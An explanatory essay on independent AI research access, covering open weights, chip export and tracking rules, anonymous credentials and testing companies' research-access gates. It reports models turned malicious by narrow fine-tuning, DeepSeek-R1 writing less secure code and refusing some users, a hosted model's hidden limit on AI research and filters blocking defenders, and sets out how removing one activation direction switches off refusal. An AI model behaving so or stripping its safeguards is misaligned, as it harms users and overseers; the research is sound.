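A hosted service usually takes in text and returns text, though some companies also sell limited retraining. A researcher with the weights can also record the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it processes text. These recordings can be used to check whether the model distinguishes a test from real use even when its answers look the same in both cases.

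The researcher can also retrain the model, for instance to plant a fault on purpose and see whether an auditing method finds it.

A third option is to remove part of the model. A pattern in the activations may accompany a behaviour without causing it. If the behaviour disappears when the researcher deletes the pattern, the pattern probably helped to cause it. A common method starts with the activations *h* at one layer, and subtracts their average over examples without the behaviour from their average over examples with it:

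*d* = mean(*h* | behaviour) − mean(*h* | no behaviour).

The researcher then runs the model again, taking out of every activation the part that points along *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, where *u* is *d* divided by its own length.

Finally, the model file doesn't change. Another laboratory can check the file's digest to confirm that it has the same model, and can repeat the work years later. A company can alter or retire a hosted model at any time, and in 2024 AI researchers complained to the Copyright Office about changes made without notice.

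### Two studies that needed the weights

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used all of these methods in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. The team retrained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice, and the model then gave malicious answers to some ordinary questions.

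They calculated the direction *d* from the model's activations when it gave malicious and acceptable answers. Removing it sharply reduced the misbehaviour, and this also worked on copies of the model that they had retrained on other kinds of bad advice. Different kinds of bad training therefore seem to cause the misbehaviour through a similar internal change in this model, which auditors can look for. A companion study by the same group produced the misbehaviour in models with only half a billion parameters, which run on an ordinary laptop.

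In the second study, a 2025 audit, the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about who would use them. About 19% of the programs had security flaws when the request included no such details, compared with about 27% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The model refused 45% of requests for users connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, although its written reasoning often included a full plan for the program.

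CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so it could rule out a filter in DeepSeek's hosted service as the cause of the refusals. It doubted that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested emergent misalignment as one possible explanation. The Tibet result seems to be among the largest of many comparisons, so part of the difference could be chance. But anyone with enough computing power can rerun the test on the same model.

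### Questions that open models can't answer

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Virginia Business reported that security specialists who protested against the shutdown of Fable 5 in June described China's open models as just months behind. They had a reason to stress the small gap, since it made the shutdown look pointless. Anthropic would rather emphasise its lead, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a similar estimate. He wrote that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's.

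Open models' average lag is a poor predictor of their lag on any one task. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Opus 4.8 nearly matched the unfiltered Fable 5 at reproducing known vulnerabilities but did much worse at exploiting Firefox crashes. A researcher trying to measure the most dangerous abilities of new models could miss them entirely by testing an open model that is six months behind.

Large models are also expensive to run. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one:

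- Qwen2.5-14B at one byte per parameter takes 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.
- DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it takes 671 gigabytes. That is at least nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, before allowing for working memory.
- Retraining every parameter takes about 16 bytes for each, or 224 gigabytes for the Qwen model and more than 130 chips for DeepSeek-R1. Researchers often avoid this by training a small add-on instead, as Soligo and colleagues did.

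A university can rent the chips by the hour. The cloud company will probably still check the payer's identity, but it has little reason to care what the research finds.

A result from an open-weight model may also not hold for a closed one. The misalignment study gives a good reason to look for the same fault in Claude or GPT, but outsiders can't measure those models' activations to check for it. A hosted product also includes filters and hidden instructions as well as a model. Studying Qwen could not have revealed Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, or how often Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocks defenders. Evaluators like METR still depend on the companies to investigate such questions.

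### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the leading American models. The Next Web reports that the White House accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

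Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the accusation against Moonshot because Fable 5 had been available so briefly, about three weeks in total by 20 July, when the dispute was already in the news. Moonshot is therefore unlikely to have built its whole model from Fable's answers, but it could have used them late in training.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the first group, and Anthropic did not sign. Before OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

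The signatories argue that outsiders can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The two studies above support the first claim, and Fable 5's hidden limit supports the second. The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, as Fable 5's customers had found out in June. Many signatories would also gain commercially. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips.

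Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He considers open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and thinks a ban on their use by American businesses would achieve little because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against distillation on an industrial scale
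- compulsory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Masnick thinks this amounts to banning whatever makes open models good. He sees distillation as a form of learning and says that calling it theft is nonsense. David Sacks, an administration adviser, has warned that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The Next Web notes that Anthropic has a more direct commercial grievance than anyone else in the argument, although this doesn't make its safety case wrong.

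Masnick's charge is too broad, since Amodei's tests would also apply to Anthropic and would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities. But the same test could be much harder for open models to pass. A closed model can rely on filters on the company's servers, while an open model has to be safe even after someone removes its safeguards. A strict test could therefore block the strongest open models even without a ban. Researchers would still have the small models but would fall further behind on the large ones.

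### Weights that nobody can take back

The main argument against releasing weights is that a release is permanent. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone within hours of receiving the June order. It couldn't have withdrawn the model if it had published the weights, even after discovering something far worse than Amazon's bypass. The signatories concede that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

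Removing the safeguards is also easy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) covered 13 open chat models. For each model, it calculated a direction, *d*, from the difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. With *d* removed, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Researchers can use this technique to study refusal, but anyone can also use it to turn refusal off, and the change can be written permanently into the weights.

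How much this matters depends on what the model can do. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another release adds little risk. Releasing a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would add much more. The signatories say defenders need models as good as the attackers'. That makes sense for software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then repair it, but it is much less convincing for biology. Amodei worries that attackers could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

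Developers may be able to leave out the dangerous knowledge instead of relying on refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data for a set of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so the method would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents. Amodei also mentions joint work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

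### The chip rule of November 2026

Research on open weights also needs chips, and new American export rules affect who can get them. Until November, American export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), did not stop an overseas data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company that could not have imported the same chips. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion.

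Its new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other listed countries. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

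"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. A university experiment on eight H100s uses about 1% of the threshold amount.

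The threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's affected customers combined, and it can cover several linked sites. A data centre close to the limit might therefore turn away a small Chinese university group as well as large companies. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres serving companies in the listed countries must also identify their end users. This may make it harder for a researcher to rent chips abroad under a pseudonym.

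The rule may affect research mainly by delaying new open models for researchers everywhere, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones and the rule could slow their training. But it also formally repeals an earlier regulation, never enforced, that would have put export controls on certain model weights.

### Chips that report their location

A licence is of little use if someone later smuggles the chip to another country. Congress is therefore considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing they haven't gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible methods.

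The signal method is a form of attestation in which the chip proves roughly where it is:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs and returns as a phone would.
2. The landmark measures the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres.
3. Several landmarks repeat the test, which narrows the area.

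By delaying a reply, the owner can make the chip look farther away but not nearer. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence as long as the key is safe, while failing it may only mean the network is slow. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining signals with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers. The centre expects the system to produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the centre puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

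The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, but he has nothing in writing. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text allows "periodic" inspections, which might give a company time to move incriminating items off-site before auditors arrive. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

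No American law yet requires chips to report their location. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but Congress had not passed the package. Three days earlier, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, but gave no start date. The tool estimates location from server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

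The Chip Security Act, as Faisal describes it, covers only location and inventory, but some proposals go further. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested a security module that could stop a chip from working without up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. Regulators could use similar hardware to limit what a chip runs.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | University laboratory | Hobbyist |
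|---|---|---|---|
| November chip rule | In force | Harder to import advanced chips in the five countries; Chinese groups may lose rented ones | Doesn't affect a chip already at home |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Would cover advanced chips exported to laboratories abroad, but not chips that stay in the United States | Probably only owners of very powerful chips abroad |
| Nvidia's tracking tool | Announced, no start date | Only through a neocloud outside the United States | The same |
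| Chips that run only licensed work | Proposal | Anyone who buys or rents one | The same |
| Ban on US companies using Chinese open models | Under discussion in July | Indirectly, if American websites and clouds stop carrying the models | The same |

The licensed-work proposal would damage this route most, because a researcher with the weights and a chip would again need someone's permission to use them. The location measures would not damage it, because they check where a chip is, not what it runs. A laboratory worried about a ban can keep its own copies of the models it depends on, with their digests, as long as the law still allows it to run them.

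## Setting the terms of an exception and measuring whether it works

A researcher who has to study a company's newest hosted model needs an exception, because open weights don't help with that. Whoever drafts the exception should expect the company to refuse too many people, because people will blame it for the attack if it admits an attacker, but hardly anyone will notice the missing study if it refuses a researcher. Banks have similar incentives under money-laundering rules, and officials have measured some of the results.

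### What banks did under money-laundering rules

A bank that serves a money launderer can face a large fine, while turning away an honest charity usually costs it only the profit on one account. Let *B* be that profit, *L* the expected cost of admitting a criminal, and *p* the chance that an applicant is one. The bank gains by admitting the applicant only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means

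*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is $100 and *L* is $1 million (both invented figures), the limit is about 0.01%. If one charity in 1,000 (0.1%) is a front for criminals, the bank does best by refusing all 1,000. If it also had to count the $5,000 that an account might be worth to an honest charity, the limit would rise to about 0.5% and the bank would accept them.

Real banks seem to behave somewhat like this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) estimates that 80% of them had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 points. Small businesses that handle a lot of cash were among the business customers they most often cut off.

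That figure counts banks, not accounts, and some of the closed accounts no doubt belonged to launderers. A more telling result from the survey is that an estimated 80% of the banks limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk because those customers drew extra attention from regulators. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021), bank representatives gave similar reasons for restricting nonprofits that send money to risky countries: the cost of the checks, scrutiny from regulators, and uncertainty about what regulators expected.

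About two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported banking difficulties, and banks had refused accounts to 10% of them, according to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*. The Charity & Security Network commissioned the study, according to congressional testimony by its researcher, Eckert (2018). In Britain, the financial regulator's review, FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), collected data from 34 firms. The middle half of these firms refused between 0.2% and 11.4% of business account applications in a year.

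*Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021) found that fines and compliance costs don't by themselves explain why banks refused to serve whole sectors. *The Weight of Compliance* (Agca, Slutzky and Zeume) found that stricter enforcement made small American banks shrink and large ones grow, but that total lending did not fall any further in the counties most exposed to money laundering. Many borrowers presumably found another bank. A researcher who is refused access to an unreleased Claude model can't go elsewhere for it, because only Anthropic can give access.

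None of these studies counted how many of the refused customers were innocent. They are evidence of the direction of the bias but not its size, so the designer of an exception to AI identity checks has to measure wrongful refusals directly.

### Seven terms to put in writing

| Term | What goes wrong without it | How that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility by conduct | Capable people without an institution fail | Individuals fail more often than employees with similar records |
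| Proof without a name | Researchers who work under a pseudonym stay away | Hardly any of them apply |
| Freedom to publish | The company can block or delay unwelcome findings | Approved projects produce only favourable papers, or none |
| Confidentiality of unpublished work | The company can train its next model on the test questions | That model does better on questions the company has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't |
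| Deadlines | The company can refuse people by never answering | A low refusal rate alongside many old, undecided applications |
| Reasons for refusal | Applicants can't correct a mistake | People reapply with the wrong documents |
| Outside appeal | The company judges its own mistakes | Appeals almost never succeed, even for people who clearly meet the rules |

Many programmes ask for an employer's name because it is quick to check. Anyone drafting an exception should work out what the name is supposed to prove. If it is permission to attack a system, a letter from the system's owner is better evidence. If it is supervision, an outside reviewer could supervise someone who works alone. The American copyright exemption for security research already depends on the researcher's conduct rather than their employer.

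Rules about conduct are hard to apply to newcomers, who have no record. Newcomers can start with lower-risk access and earn further access by using it properly.

### Proving eligibility without a name

An anonymous credential lets someone prove that they passed a check without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a primer by Matthew Green, who challenged Section 1201 in court, describes the basic version. Applied to AI research, it would work like this:

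1. An issuer, such as a professional association, checks the researcher's documents and record once.
2. The researcher's computer picks a long random serial number and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number.
3. The computer removes the disguise. The researcher now has the issuer's valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen.
4. Later, the researcher sends the number and signature to the AI company. The company checks the signature against the issuer's public key, confirms that nobody has used the number before, and grants access.

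One way to make the disguise uses RSA, a common signature system. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, if each result is replaced by its remainder after division by *n*. To get a signature on *m*, a fingerprint of the serial number, the researcher picks a random *r* and sends *m* · *r*ᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and gets *m*ᵈ · *r*. The researcher divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, the signature on *m*. Since *r* is random, the issuer and the AI company can't match the signature to a person even if they compare records.

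Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare and Apple use to tell ordinary visitors from abusive ones, works similarly. Each token can be used only once, so a researcher would need one for every request or session. Newer designs let people reuse a credential, which contains a secret key, *K*. For each use, the researcher's computer derives a new serial number from *K*, the date and a counter that runs from 0 to *N* − 1. A zero-knowledge proof shows the company that the number came from a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. Anyone who exceeds *N* uses in a day has to repeat a number, which the company will notice. This also limits the harm from lent or stolen credentials, because all copies of a credential share the same daily limit.

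**Revocation.** According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), nobody can cancel a Privacy Pass token while the issuer's key remains valid. Green describes a way to ban the holder of a reusable credential. At each visit the company sends a random label, and the researcher returns a number calculated from the label and their key, *K*. To ban someone, the company puts that label and number on a list. Every later visitor must prove that their key would not have produced any number on the list. The company never learns whom it banned, but the proof takes longer as the list grows.

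*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes anonymous credentials for automated web visitors. The system can limit how often each visitor makes requests, but it can't audit what a particular visitor does. This is a serious gap for an AI company, because a plan to attack a power grid might look harmless in any single request. The company could instead exchange the credential for a pseudonym that lasts for one project, then read the project's requests together without knowing the user's name.

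An AI provider may still need a researcher's name after serious misuse. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes a two-stage method for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. After a confirmed fault, one committee can link it to other faults from the same credential. If there are enough linked faults, a separate committee can authorise revealing the participant's identity. Software can confirm these technical faults, such as submitting twice in a round. Identifying misuse of an AI model requires judgment, so a researcher should be able to contest the finding before anyone reveals their name.

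**Dependence on the issuer.** The issuer can wrongly refuse people, just as the AI company can. If researchers must get a new token for each session, they also lose access whenever the issuer's servers fail, as Green's second *Anonymous credentials* (2026) post warns. A researcher is hidden only among the people the same issuer has approved, so an issuer with four members offers very little anonymity. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that several issuers could follow one policy, and that a proof could show that one of them approved the visitor without revealing which.

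What a researcher types can identify them even if their credential is perfect. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match unsigned conversations to users whose earlier conversations they had. They correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 people using coding assistants, and for up to 10% of a larger group of chatbot users. At that setting they also wrongly matched 10% of users who weren't in their records, so a match is only a lead. Rewriting the text to remove personal details and habits of style made almost no difference. A pseudonymous researcher who has used the same company's models under their own name should assume the company could find them if it tried.

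### OONI's credentials for volunteers

OONI, which collects evidence of internet censorship from volunteers around the world, has begun to use anonymous credentials. It has to keep false measurements out of its data, but keeping a list of its volunteers could endanger them. OONI explains that each volunteer's app holds a credential recording when it joined and how many measurements it has sent. The app proves only that these values fall within a range, for example that it has sent between 100 and 500 measurements. OONI then issues an updated credential that raises the count by one, without seeing the total.

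If bad data starts to arrive from one network, OONI can require apps on that network to have reached a minimum age or sent at least 1,000 measurements. It can keep measurements that don't meet the rule and mark them as unverified or failed, so researchers can decide whether to use them. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* acknowledges that these rules can't precisely target one volunteer. It says such restrictions should be temporary, because accepting only apps more than six months old, for example, would turn away good contributors.

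OONI had looked at who would fail simpler checks before relying on any. Over three days in March 2025, the location an app reported didn't match its internet address in 1,196 of 16,139 cases (7.4%). Most of the mismatches seemed to come from people using VPNs, which route traffic through another place, and OONI found no significant sign of tampering. A batch of measurements with wrong times came mostly from partners in Venezuela whose devices were set to the wrong time zone. Blocking either group automatically would have lost OONI mainly honest volunteers. OONI hasn't yet gathered the long-term figures needed to judge how well the credentials work.

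### Publication and unpublished work

A company can reasonably ask for time to repair a flaw before a researcher describes it publicly. The terms should set a fixed end to that delay, after which the researcher can publish without permission. The EU's code of practice normally caps the delay at 30 business days. The terms should also prohibit the company from withdrawing access because of a result.

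The programme can make interference visible by publishing a list of approved projects when they start. If ten groups get access and three publish favourable papers, readers with the list will know to ask what happened to the other seven, although some of those will have found nothing interesting.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange when the model runs on the company's computers. The terms can bar the company from training on the questions, limit access to staff who investigate misuse, and set a date for deletion. Researchers can partly check the ban on training. They write 200 questions, divide them at random, and send only half. When the next model appears, they ask it all 200. If it gets 80% of the questions they sent right and 65% of those they withheld, it has probably learned from the ones they sent. Similar scores would suggest that the company hadn't trained on the questions, but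 researchers still wouldn't know whether employees had read them.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

Missing the deadline for deciding an application needs to have a consequence. An overdue application could go straight to the appeal body and count as a refusal in the published figures, but approving it automatically would be reckless for the most dangerous tools. Decisions to withdraw access need a deadline too. When the British regulator reported in 2023, the government was raising the minimum notice for closing a bank account from 60 to 90 days. An AI company that suspects an attack can't wait that long, so it should be able to suspend an account at once but then have to decide the case within days.

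When nobody has to record a proper reason for a refusal, the records can be unreliable, as happened at some UK banks. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) examined why firms refused or closed accounts. Some firms had put "other" for a large proportion of cases, and many found errors in their recorded reasons when they checked by hand. As a result, the regulator couldn't say precisely how much harm the refusals did.

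Applicants also have to guess why they were refused. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, quotes a charity trustee who said that two banks refused the charity an account and only hinted that its work in Sierra Leone was "a problem". Middle East Eye reports that charities have had to defend themselves without knowing why a bank closed their account.

When an AI company refuses an applicant, it can name the rule and the evidence that was missing or out of date, such as a client reference that is more than a year old, without describing how it detects fraud. Companies can fairly object that more detail would teach criminals how to pass, but the appeal body should see everything.

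Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a useful model for that body. Individuals, small businesses and small charities can go to it after complaining to the bank. It has a team that can assess sensitive matters such as suspected financial crime, and it can order a bank to reopen an account. A reviewer who could only recommend access would be much weaker. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a regulator makes the original decision.

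Appealing is harder for anonymous researchers. A contributor to *ZK API Usage Credits*, a forum discussion about paying for AI models anonymously, points out that users can't dispute a charge without revealing who they are. The terms of an exception could let researchers identify themselves only to the body that hears appeals.

### Testing the gate with real applicants

A company's published refusal rate can mislead even if it is accurate. British banks appeared to refuse between 1% and 35.7% of applications for basic accounts. The regulator later found that much of the variation came from differences in how banks kept records and when they ran their checks. Some banks screened people for financial crime before the basic-account application began, so they recorded very few refusals. An AI company could likewise report few refusals if most people give up at the document check.

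An outside group can measure wrongful refusals by sending eligible people through the whole process:

1. Recruit volunteers who really want access, and include those most likely to fail, such as people without an employer or with a foreign passport. They apply truthfully with their own documents.
2. Explain the risks and get their consent. A failed check can stop a volunteer from trying again, and the company may keep a copy of their passport.
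3. Before anyone applies, have two people compare each volunteer with the published rules independently. Use only those whom both consider eligible.
4. Don't tell the company who the volunteers are, or it may treat them better than other applicants. It can agree to the test in advance without knowing the names.
5. Record every request for documents, delay, reason and result, starting from the first page an applicant sees. Count anyone who gets no answer by the deadline as refused.
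6. After approval, send a fixed set of requests that the rules allow. Someone whose permitted work the filter still blocks hasn't really got access.
7. Appeal every refusal, and publish the results for all the volunteers, including those who gave up.

The number of volunteers determines what a clean result means. If the true rate of wrongful refusal is *r*, the chance that *n* eligible people all get in is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with no refusals, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

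*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Eligible applicants, none refused | True refusal rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

So a test with 30 volunteers can reveal that a company wrongly refuses many eligible people, but it can't establish that such refusals are rare. If the company wrongly refused 20% of eligible people, the chance of seeing no refusals among 30 would be about 0.1%. But 30 approvals can't rule out a refusal rate of 9%, and a single refusal would raise the upper limit on that rate to about 15%. The table's first row matters when a group is small. If three of the 30 volunteers work under a pseudonym and all three get in, the company could still be refusing most such people.

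These calculations assume that the volunteers resemble other eligible applicants and that one decision doesn't affect the next. With 299 volunteers from one university, the test would mostly measure how the company treats that university. The result also goes out of date when the company changes its rules.

A company could pass this test by admitting everybody. To measure wrongful admissions, it can authorise testers to submit applications that ought to fail, such as one with an expired certificate or a client who doesn't exist. Without that authorisation, the testers would be committing the fraud that the checks are meant to prevent.

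Researchers who compare models from several companies need approval from each one. If three companies each admit 90% of eligible researchers, and their decisions are independent, only about 73% (0.9³) can study all three models. For 90% to get access to all three, each company would have to admit about 96.5%. Refusals probably overlap, since the same missing document can cause a refusal everywhere. If the decisions aren't independent, the share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

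The companies could rely on a single shared review. If it admitted 90% of researchers, those researchers could compare all three models, but the remaining 10% would have no access to any of them, compared with 0.1% under three independent reviews. It would be better for each company to accept the others' approvals but disregard their refusals. Each company would then have to trust the most lenient of the three, and would want the results of the wrongful-admission tests before agreeing.
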